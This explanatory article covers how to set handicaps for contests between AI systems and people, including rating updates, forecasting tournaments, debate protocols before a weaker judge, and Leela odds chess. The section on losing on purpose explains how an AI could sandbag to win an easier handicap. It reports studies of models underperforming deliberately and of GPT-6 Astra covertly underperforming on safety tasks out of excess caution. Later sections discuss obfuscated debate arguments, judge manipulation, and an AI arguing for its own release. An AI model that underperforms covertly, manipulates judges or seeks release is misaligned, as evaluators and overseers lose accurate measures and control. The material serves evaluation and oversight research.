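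Bayesian procedures need no special treatment for delay if they record the handicap used in each game. A late win at an old, low handicap then counts as evidence about that handicap, not as evidence that the current one is too low. While results are outstanding, the procedure sets a worse handicap for some games than it otherwise would, but the delay does not cause growing oscillations in the handicap.

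The tester can also adjust the handicap using provisional results, such as a judge's verdict before anyone has checked the answer, but this equalises the provisional score. Suppose a judge declares the AI the winner in 60% of contests when it deserves to win 50%. The rule raises the handicap until the judge's figure is 50%. The AI then deserves to win only about 40%, and the handicap is about 70 rating points too high. Once true results start to arrive, the tester can use them to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it, provided the bias has stayed the same.

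For most purposes the best plan is to search for the handicap adaptively and then test it in new games without changing it. In the example above, 50 games with a Bayesian procedure would reduce the typical error from 200 points to about 48. The tester then fixes the handicap, plays 100 new games and reports only those. Late results cause no problem in this second stage because the tester doesn't use them until the end. The handicap will still be slightly wrong, but the 100 games measure the error, and their result is as easy to interpret as that of any fixed-handicap test.

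### Adjusting during a game

A program can nearly eliminate the delay by adjusting its strength after each move, without waiting for a result. Fujita (2021), in *AlphaDDA*, built three versions of such a program on AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play. AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate who is winning and a tree search to choose its moves. AlphaDDA keeps the trained network, averages its estimates over the last few positions, and plays worse when the average favours AlphaDDA.

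The first version does this by searching less. In Connect4, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, the number of simulated continuations per move is

$$N = 10^{-2(v - 1.4)}$$

rounded up and limited to 200. The average estimate $v$ runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program therefore searches at full strength until $v$ reaches about 0.25. When it is sure of winning, it runs only seven simulations. The second version instead switches off random parts of the network, so that its judgement becomes less accurate. The third looks for moves that bring the estimate back to even.

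Fujita tested them in Connect4 and two sizes of Othello, with 100 games against each of eight programs. In full-size Othello, AlphaZero was rated 548 points above one of the simpler opponents, so it should have scored 96% against it. The version that varied its search scored 66%, which corresponds to a gap of about 115 points. It was also close to even against the full-strength AlphaZero, with 56 wins and 44 losses. It did about as well against the three opponents that were not used to choose the settings as against the other five.

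Some of these results are less balanced than they look. In Othello, the same version won 59 games and lost 39 against one of those three opponents, but it won 45 of 50 when it moved first and only 14 of 50 when it moved second. Fujita's standard for successful adjustment was also generous, since it counted 79 wins and 20 losses as a success.

The method can weaken play only so far, and it depends on the network's predictions being accurate. Even with a single simulation per move, the trained network is much stronger than a player who moves at random, and AlphaDDA beat that player in 96 of 100 Othello games. In one Connect4 game, the network predicted a win so strongly that AlphaDDA searched too little to find its opponent's threat to win on the next move, and it lost. The version that aimed for an even position gave up its advantages, could not recover them late in the game and lost almost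 every game against most of the competent opponents.

Fujita intended AlphaDDA as a training partner for people, but every opponent in the tests was a program. A person could learn to exploit it by appearing to lose until it stopped searching carefully. It also measures the gap in strength poorly, because the handicap changes on every move. It gets feedback during the game only because a network can evaluate an unfinished position well, and no estimate of similar quality is available in a debate about an unsolved question.

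### When the truth takes months

Forecasting tournaments show how hard it is to set a handicap when results arrive late. Entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers can't score them until the outcomes are known. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. It projected that AI would overtake its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

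AI systems quickly closed the gap with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that they matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI beat hundreds of entrants to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won it. Other AI systems finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

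These results do not establish how large the AI's lead is, or whether it leads the best people at all. The July finding that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable does not show that they were equal. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that enters AI systems in the Cup, compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. Still, a tester who gave the AI a head start based on the February report would probably have been helping the stronger side by September.

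The update rule would have had trouble keeping up. Suppose a tester runs one contest a week and each result takes 13 weeks to arrive. To avoid overshooting, $K$ can be no more than about 19, which gives an adjustment time of 37 weeks. If the AI meanwhile gains $g$ points a week on its opponents, the handicap ends up $g/a$ points too low, or about 180 points if the AI gains five points a week. The delay increases this gap by limiting how large $a$ can be.

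A natural handicap in forecasting is to make the stronger side forecast earlier. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, 300 days ahead, could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. On that measure, making superforecasters forecast 240 days earlier roughly equalises the two groups, but it also delays the feedback further.

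To avoid the wait, developers of AI forecasters give a system only the information that was available at some past date, ask it about events since then and score it immediately. A tester could compare its answers with forecasts that people made at the time. However, the system may have already learned the outcomes in training, or the supposedly old material may include later information. Metaculus uses questions about the future because nobody knows the answers yet.

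Scoring the AI against the current crowd forecast is quicker than waiting for results, but it penalises the AI for being right when the crowd is wrong. This penalty may matter more as AI systems improve. FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasters, bets on questions where its system disagrees with a prediction market, and Hindustan Times reports a gain of 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. A few months of trading is weak evidence of skill, but a score based on agreement with the market would count each disagreement as an error.

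A forecast of what the economy will do if a certain party wins an election can never be scored if the party loses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Newer systems may have improved, but experts consulted for the article thought they still trailed superforecasters. A tester who adjusted the AI's handicap using results from ordinary questions could easily set it too high for conditional ones.

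### Losing on purpose

The update rule shows how much an AI can gain by sandbagging. At $K = 32$, losing a game it could have won leaves the handicap 32 points lower than a win would have, and losing ten in a row lowers it by 160. If the contest was even before those ten losses, the AI would then have a 72% chance of winning the next game.

The AI cannot increase its total number of wins for long by losing deliberately. The formula for the total score ties wins to the change in the handicap, and in the linear approximation each deliberate loss leads to one extra win later. But the AI can choose when to win, and it gains from this if later games matter more or if the tester treats a low handicap as evidence of low ability. Late results help it further, because it can win several games at a low handicap before the first of those wins affects the handicap.

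The tester can detect an AI that loses on purpose during an adaptive search and plays properly once the handicap is frozen. If the search ended with a win rate near 50% and the AI then wins 75 of 100 games at the same handicap, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. An AI trying to look weak would underperform in both stages, and this check would miss it.

A misaligned model might hide its abilities to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic considers this possibility in a 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

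Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, tested a situation much like an adaptive handicap. Three older models answered questions after reading in a file that accuracy above 50% would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. A plain version of this warning had almost no effect. Another AI then repeatedly rewrote the warning to make it more frightening and persuasive. On multiple-choice arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 4.0%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 99.8% to 26.5%. Claude's score on programming problems hardly changed, so the effect depended on the task. The experiment shows that models can underperform on purpose under heavy pressure, but the results with the plain warning suggest that an incentive alone was not enough for these models.

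A score of 4% reveals deliberate underperformance, because someone guessing at random would do better. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to identify patients who exaggerate memory problems. To score well below chance, a person has to know the right answers and avoid them. But when the small language models in that study were told to underperform, they mostly favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so the test can miss them. It would also miss an AI that aimed for a believable 50%.

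The most recent evidence comes from a much stronger model that was not told to do badly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported results on pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, one presented as safety research and the other as work on AI capabilities. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help.

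The model underperformed covertly, but it probably wasn't sandbagging to gain an advantage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid its abilities in order to influence deployment decisions. The most likely explanation was excessive caution. When the researchers removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from six percentage points to 0.75. The motive makes little immediate difference to someone setting a handicap, because the model's score depended on how the researchers described the task, and a handicap based on the lower score would have been too light.

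Covert sandbagging may become harder to detect. Transformer, an AI policy publication, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, in which the company admits that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that, by OpenAI's account, the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

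Further training can sometimes recover hidden ability. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes how researchers trained a model to give wrong answers on command, then retrained it under the supervision of weaker models. A combination of imitation and reinforcement learning restored 88% to 99% of its performance. However, the researchers had built that model to sandbag and knew what they were trying to recover.

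None of these experiments had a model lose games to obtain an easier handicap, so how often one would do so is unknown. A tester can reduce the incentive by mixing in games that the update rule ignores, played at randomly chosen handicaps, without telling the AI which games these are. To lose only the games that affect the handicap, the AI would have to guess which ones do. The tester can also compare the results with an independent estimate of the AI's strength, taken from games it had no reason to lose.

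## Theory of debate before a weaker judge

The rating formula predicts which side will win, but the side that wins before a judge may be wrong. Debate theorists look for rules under which the true answer wins even though both debaters are far more capable than the judge.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic debate protocol in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and whether that holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

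Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, he wins. The debaters follow a single line of argument, so the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. A debater who drops that line, for example by suggesting Hawaii, loses.

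### What a weak judge can decide

To see how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, $H$ can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If one AI supplies a solution, $H$ can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters, the answer to a question $q$ is yes if

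$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, Alice can make some statement $x$ such that $H$ decides for her whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

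For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{200}$, a 61-digit number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

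Bob's job is much harder because in every round he must know which count is wrong. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him around $10^{30}$ steps. The theorem doesn't account for this work because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The result shows that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle, but it doesn't cover debaters of unequal strength.

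### When the honest side cannot find the error

A debater with limited computing power can know that an argument is wrong and still lose to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two different 300-digit primes. The honest debater knows that the claim is false, because a standard test quickly shows that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To identify it, the honest debater would need to know roughly where the factor is, and nobody knows how to find that out in a reasonable time. (The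 security of RSA encryption depends on this.)

If the honest debater guesses, it has one chance in ten of picking the right part. The dishonest debater then divides that part into ten, and the honest debater guesses again. After six rounds, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor is one in a million. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either, but can keep dividing the range without knowing.

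The judge can't just accept the honest debater's complaint that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long and correct argument. With prime numbers, the honest debater could explain the test instead. But obfuscation also arose in earlier debates between people about physics problems, where neither the judge nor the honest debater had such an easy way to expose it.

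An ordinary handicap does little against this kind of argument. For example, if the honest debater gets two complete attempts instead of one, its chance of success rises from one in a million to about two in a million.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make the debater write out every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), one debater produces a full record of its reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A debater who claimed that the 600-digit number was prime because it had no factors would have to list about $10^{300}$ failed divisions, and could never finish.

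If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs roughly $T\log T$ steps to solve it and win the debate, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$. In a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, a debater would explain why it included or excluded each study, and people would judge only the one decision that its opponent disputed.

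The guarantee holds only if a person could, at least in principle, check the entire written argument and the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Because people disagree, the debater states what share of them would accept each step, and small errors in those shares must not change the conclusion too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $K$. If every share changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can change by at most about $K$ points. $K$ is low when the answer is an average over many people's answers, and very high when it is whether an odd number of people said yes, because a single changed answer reverses that result.

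The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$. Even at $K = 1$, with the constants in the published protocol, a challenge to a step that depends on human judgement would require about 20 million judgements, because the judge has to check the stated share to within a sixth of a percentage point. The authors chose those constants for a proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer judgements. Under the published protocol, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise that to about 98%.

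### Estimating where the error is

Writing out the whole argument is impractical when it is very long. Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short and gives the critic an easier task. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. In that last round the prover receives

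$$s\,(z-\hat p)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability, and $z$ is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover chooses $s = 1$ to say that the probability is too low and $s = -1$ to say that it is too high.

Suppose the ten claims about factors are small enough to judge directly. The estimator can't tell which one is false, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false, so its average gain is zero. To do better, the prover would need some information about where the factor is, and the estimator could get the same information by querying a copy of the prover.

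Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can, on average, counter a dishonest prover. How comparable depends on the number of subclaims the prover makes at each stage. With $q$ subclaims, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The result is therefore useful mainly when the prover divides each claim into only a few subclaims.

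An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. Suppose eight of ten studies support a drug. Three of the eight would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so $\rho$ is 8/3, or about 2.7. If the conclusion instead needs all ten subclaims to be true, one error overturns it and $\rho$ is 10.

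The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of stages. Ignoring constant factors, three stages require about 19 debates for the majority argument and 1,000 for the one that needs every subclaim.

The prover has the burden of proof in this protocol. False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, but true arguments also lose if they are not stable enough, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. It also depends heavily on the exact definition of stability, which caused an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became coauthors on the July 2026 version.

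### A judge who can take in only a little

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* studies debate before a judge who can take in only limited information. In its simplest model, called feature debate, the world is a list of facts, such as the results of individual tests. Each turn, a debater must truthfully reveal one fact. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. If the debaters have enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, the judge reaches the right answer.

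With fewer turns, the result depends on the question. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether all of 100 components work. If one is broken, the honest debater can settle the question by showing it to the judge. But if the question is whether an even number of them work, and each is equally likely to work or not, the judge can still only guess after seeing 99.

Debate can also do worse than random sampling. Suppose a judge must decide whether good or bad results are more common among 100 test results, and initially considers good and bad results equally likely. In fact, 60 are good. Each debater reveals five results that support its side, so the judge sees five good and five bad, just as it would if 60 were bad, and stays at 50%. Ten results drawn at random would have pointed to the right answer about 64% of the time and to the wrong one 15% of the time, with a tie otherwise.

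### Fewer words for the AI that wants release

*Debate AI and the Decision to Release an AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, applies debate to deciding whether to let an AI out of confinement. It proposes allowing the AI that argues for its own release a shorter message than its opponent. Favouring the opponent makes sense because people can reverse a mistaken refusal later but may not be able to reverse a mistaken release. A shorter message also leaves less room for manipulation.

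One defender of the idea argued that it did not rely on truth having an advantage, because the limit would hold back the AI that wanted to get out. Another commenter objected that, although a handicap can offset an asymmetry between the debaters, the underlying process must still favour the truth.

The Elo formula shows why the objection is right. Suppose the AI arguing for release is 400 rating points more persuasive than its opponent, and being right is worth 100 points to either side. If half the AIs that ask for release are safe, the results are as follows:

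| Handicap in rating points | Safe AIs released | Unsafe AIs released | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| 400 | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| 800 | 15% | 5% | 55% |

The 400-point handicap helps because it removes an advantage in persuasion that was obscuring the smaller, 100-point advantage of being right. But it can't raise accuracy above 64%. If being right gave no advantage, the judge would be correct half the time at every handicap, and a larger handicap would only reduce the number of releases. If false claims were 100 points easier to defend than true ones, removing the gap in persuasion would reduce accuracy to 36%.

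Releasing an unsafe AI is a worse mistake than refusing to release a safe one, so the judge's accuracy is not all that matters. A tester might reasonably prefer 800 points to 400 because it cuts the share of unsafe AIs released from 36% to 5%. Refusing every request would cut that share to zero without any debate, so a debate is worth holding only if it leads to the release of safe AIs more often than unsafe ones. This requires truth to have some advantage.

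If the two debaters are copies of the same model, there may be no gap in persuasion. The decisions would then be most accurate without a handicap, at 64%, and a handicap of 400 points would give the results in the last row of the table. Giving one debater a shorter allowance would only impose a burden of proof on that debater. This may still be sensible, but the tester should set the allowance by weighing the two kinds of mistake, since there is no difference in strength to measure.

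These calculations treat a word limit as a fixed number of rating points, but in feature debate it can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose there are 100 test results, and the debater arguing that most are good may reveal four while its opponent may reveal six. The judge sees four good results and six bad ones and concludes that most are bad, whether 60 of the 100 are good or only 40.

A penalty on something other than length has a similar problem. In an online discussion of debaters that might manipulate the judge, one participant suggested letting a debater ask the judge to stop reading its opponent. The judge would stop, and the debater that asked would win 25% of the time. Another participant pointed out that a manipulator would then win 75% of the time even when its opponent caught it. Raising the 25% to 75% would deter manipulation, but a losing debater could then ask the judge to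 stop and probably win. No fixed percentage solves both problems, because the right verdict depends on whether the manipulation was real.

### When the handicapped side is right

The tester applies the handicap to the side arguing for release because it doesn't know which side is honest. If the AI is safe, the side arguing for release is the honest one, and it gets fewer words to make its case. How much this matters depends largely on whether the truth takes longer to explain than the lie.

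Irving and colleagues give a reason to think it often doesn't. Long arguments are usually long because they cover many separate points, whereas a debate pursues only one. An AI arguing for release would only have to answer the particular danger its opponent raised, and then the opponent's reply, rather than show that it was safe in every situation.

But the chain of answers can still be too long for the allowance. In the prime-counting debate, Alice needs 200 rounds to defend a correct total. If she has only 150, the debate ends with a range of about $10^{15}$ numbers that the judge cannot check, so the judge cannot tell that her total is right. A handicap that removes the last quarter of her turns therefore leaves her without a proof, and even a small cut in length can have a disproportionate effect.

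The effect of a word limit also depends on how many objections the opponent may raise. Suppose an accusation takes 50 words and a proper answer takes 100. If the opponent has 1,000 words and the AI arguing for release has 500, the opponent can make 20 accusations and the AI can answer five. A judge who treats the other 15 as admissions will reject a safe AI almost every time. If the opponent has to choose one accusation and stay with it, as in the holiday example, 500 words may be plenty. A tester who wants to limit length should therefore also limit the number of objections, and check in trial debates that an honest answer to a typical objection fits within the limit.

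Some knowledge is hard to explain at any reasonable length. An experienced engineer may correctly recognise a sound design from having seen hundreds of others, without being able to give a layperson an argument they can check step by step. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't cover such cases because it requires such an argument in writing. Prover-estimator debate requires the prover to answer every subclaim correctly and to have a stable argument. In both protocols, an AI can be right and still lose because the judge cannot verify its answer.

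Mistaken refusals are easier to accept when the AI can try again, but repeated attempts also make a mistaken release more likely. Under the 800-point handicap, an unsafe AI wins release in about 5% of debates. If each attempt is independent and one win is enough, it has about a 42% chance of release within ten attempts. A tester who allows new attempts would have to raise the handicap each time or require the AI to win several debates in a row.

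## Matches between people and stronger game programs

The rules of a board game determine the winner, so a mistaken judge can't affect the result of a handicap match. That result still depends on more than the players' strength. How much a missing knight hurts a chess program's results depends on whether its developers prepared it to play without one, and on how long its opponent has to think.

The longest record comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a program that volunteers built using AlphaZero's methods. By December 2025, versions of Leela that start without one or more pieces had played over a million games on Lichess. Most of the figures below come from people who work on the program, who naturally want it to look strong.

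### Training a program to play a piece down

An ordinary chess program plays odds games poorly because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. Under that assumption, a program that is a knight down is losing whatever it plays, so little in its calculations favors a confusing move over a quiet exchange of pieces. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if the program has to give up more material.

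Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. This wasn't enough to beat David Navara, a strong grandmaster, when Leela played without one of its knights. Navara won their series of rapid and blitz games 7–3 in March 2024, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that at larger handicaps the network seemed to "hallucinate" its missing bishops and neglected the weaknesses that their absence left among its pawns.

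The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. In Larry Kaufman's forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, developer Kolby McGowan explains that Leela plays a piece down against another network that imitates human players, and the two never swap colours. The new network, trained on these games, learns to predict odds play from one colour and human play, including mistakes, from the other. Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, says that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, compared with the millions needed to train one from scratch.

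*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela, using the first of these networks, played 18 games against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights, and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The previous best record at knight odds and that speed belonged to another program, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. If all these grandmasters were equally strong, Leela's result would be about 400 rating points better than Komodo Dragon's.

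### A search that expects mistakes

The next advance changed how Leela searches. An ordinary search soon finds the reply that defeats a trap, so the program drops the idea, and longer searches do this more thoroughly. According to a commenter on an analysis of Leela's odds games, an earlier version played worse when it examined more than about 1,000 continuations, because it refuted its own best ideas. Cutting that version's computing time as a handicap could therefore have made it stronger.

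*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a search that avoids this and reports a big gain in strength at odds chess. For the opponent's turns in an imagined line of play, the search chooses moves from a fixed estimate of what that opponent is likely to play, so the imagined opponent makes mistakes at the same rate however long the search runs. The developers added this to the bots in February 2025. They later divided each search between the new method and the ordinary one, because a program that always relies on mistakes will blunder when its opponent doesn't make them. McGowan says that the combined search still stops choosing its tricks if it runs long enough.

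The value of the missing knight as a handicap therefore changed at least twice within a year, although the rules for the handicap stayed the same. The table shows three matches played before the second change.

| Opponent at knight odds | Time for the human player | Leela's network | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | rapid and blitz | ordinary, with contempt | 3 out of 10 |
| Awonder Liang | rapid and blitz | trained for odds | 9½ out of 14 |
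| Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | trained for odds | 3½ out of 8 |

Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion rated 2473, played his match in January 2025. He won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long troubled chess programs. Once ahead, he played safe and took draws by repetition, even in games where he had extra material. Leela's score corresponds to a rating of about 2430 when it plays a knight down at this speed, with a standard error of about 75 points. If Benjamin had tried to win those drawn games, the score could have changed in either player's favor.

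Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, later lost to Leela by 14–2 at knight odds and by 9½–4½ at rook odds, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more. These scores suggest that giving up a rook weakened Leela by about 210 rating points more than giving up a knight, but the standard error is about 150, and Leela's hardware improved between the two matches. Colour also affects the comparison, because Nakamura had White in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games, and Leela's developers estimate that playing White is worth about 100 rating points in odds chess, several times its value in an ordinary game.

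### The Jerusalem tournament

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the results of an event on 29 November 2025, when 19 people met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela over the internet. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. The organisers paid prizes for wins and draws, and playing together at the club ruled out help from other programs.

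Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, averaged 2166. Leela's performance rating, the rating that would make its score the expected one, was 2321, with a standard error of about 57 points. The five people who won had to play almost perfectly. Each had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% or more. Leela kept the positions complicated and recovered a little at a time until its opponent made one serious mistake.

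Leela did surprisingly well against the better players. It scored 68% against the titled players, all rated at least 2150, for a performance rating of 2417. By subtraction, it scored 75% against everyone else, whose ratings averaged about 270 points lower. From that 75%, the Elo formula would predict only 39% against the titled players.

The Leela Chess Zero project has seen this pattern before and explains that Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. That explanation doesn't fit this tournament, where the titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others 3 of 14. Inaccurate ratings may be part of the cause. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and improving young players are often stronger than their ratings. If most of the underrated players were in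 the lower group, Leela's performance against that group would look too low. The difference between the two performance ratings is also less than twice its standard error, so some of it may be due to chance.

The organisers changed a few handicaps for the second round based on the first-round results. Two players who had beaten Leela at rook odds then lost to it at knight odds. One was the top-rated player in the field, and the project took this as support for its belief that a player needs a rating of about 2600 for an even match at knight odds and this speed. But one game against one player is hardly any evidence, and Benjamin's match, though against an earlier version, suggested a figure nearly 200 points lower.

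### How much the clock is worth

The Leela Chess Zero project compares the Jerusalem result with 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Most games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above its rating in Jerusalem. The usual estimate of the difference in quality between blitz and classical play is around 500 points, so the project suggests that odds play widens the gap.

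The comparison doesn't establish that. The gap is 492 points when measured against Jerusalem's titled players alone, and that is the usual amount. The two groups also differ in more than the time they had, since one consists of elite players who chose to play online and the other is mostly teenagers and young adults playing for prizes.

Even so, a gap of about 500 points is very large compared with the effect of changing which piece the program starts without. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in classical play, rook odds make an even match for a player rated about 2400 and knight odds for one rated about 2600, and that cutting the human's time from 90 minutes to 45 raises both figures by about 100. By these estimates, halving the human's time helps Leela half as much as starting without a knight instead of a rook. At queen odds, the project put an earlier version anywhere from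 2000 to 2700, depending only on the time control.

Leela moves quickly in both formats, so the extra time in a classical game goes almost entirely to the person. A slow time control is therefore a second handicap, in addition to the missing piece. A result reported as "even at rook odds" is hard to interpret unless the tester also states which version of the program played and how long each side had to think.

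### A queen for a knight

In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered a $300 prize for beating a version of Leela that starts without its queen against an opponent who starts without a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the rules and results. Entrants needed a chess title and a Lichess blitz rating above 2500. To win, they had to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours.

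The games were first played at three minutes each with no added time, though two slightly different limits were also allowed. After 300 games Leela had scored over 86% against the strongest entrants, so the organisers added one second a move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave a winner over a minute on top of the original three.

Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the new limit. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in FIDE blitz, won the prize with a total score of 20–14 after losing on his first day. The next best, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and only two others reached about 30%. Leela's performance rating was about 2614 on the FIDE classical scale, 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on chess.com. All four ratings are for the same games, so a tester who mixed up the scales could misjudge the handicap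 by more than 400 points.

Leela had performed over 100 points better without the extra second. But most of the slower games came later, after the players had practised against it, so some of the decline may be due to what they had learned. Xiong said that his earlier fast games against the full queen-odds bot had helped him a good deal, and more practice might have lowered Leela's score. A network trained for this handicap might have raised it, since Leela used one trained for rook odds.

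The prize also affected how people played. Entrants found it fairly easy to draw by repetition while Leela was far behind, but draws generally didn't help them win the prize. For example, an entrant who expected to score 30% by playing on could score 50% by drawing every game. Playing on for the prize therefore lowered entrants' expected scores and raised Leela's performance rating. Kaufman says in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that simple tactics decided some of Leela's wins and a series of small errors decided others.

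Xiong's 20–14 score is weak evidence that he was the stronger side. If there were no draws, an evenly matched player would score at least 20 in 34 games about one time in five.

### Players who choose their odds and when to stop

Most of Leela's million games were played outside tournaments, by people who picked a handicap and played as long as they liked. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots the results of many of these games by handicap, time control and the human player's rating. People did worse in the data than the author's own games suggested they should, and the paper offers two explanations. The first is that people who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested. The second is that Leela moves almost instantly, so people copy its speed and play worse than they would against another person.

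Pooled results can depend heavily on when each player stops. Suppose two players have the same rating, but one beats Leela in 60% of games and the other in 20%. The better one gets bored and stops after 10 games, while the other plays 90. Together they win 24 of 100 games, although the average of their two winning rates is 40%. The pooled figure makes Leela look about 130 rating points stronger than the average would. In the real data, one spike in the graphs, at the heaviest handicap, came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

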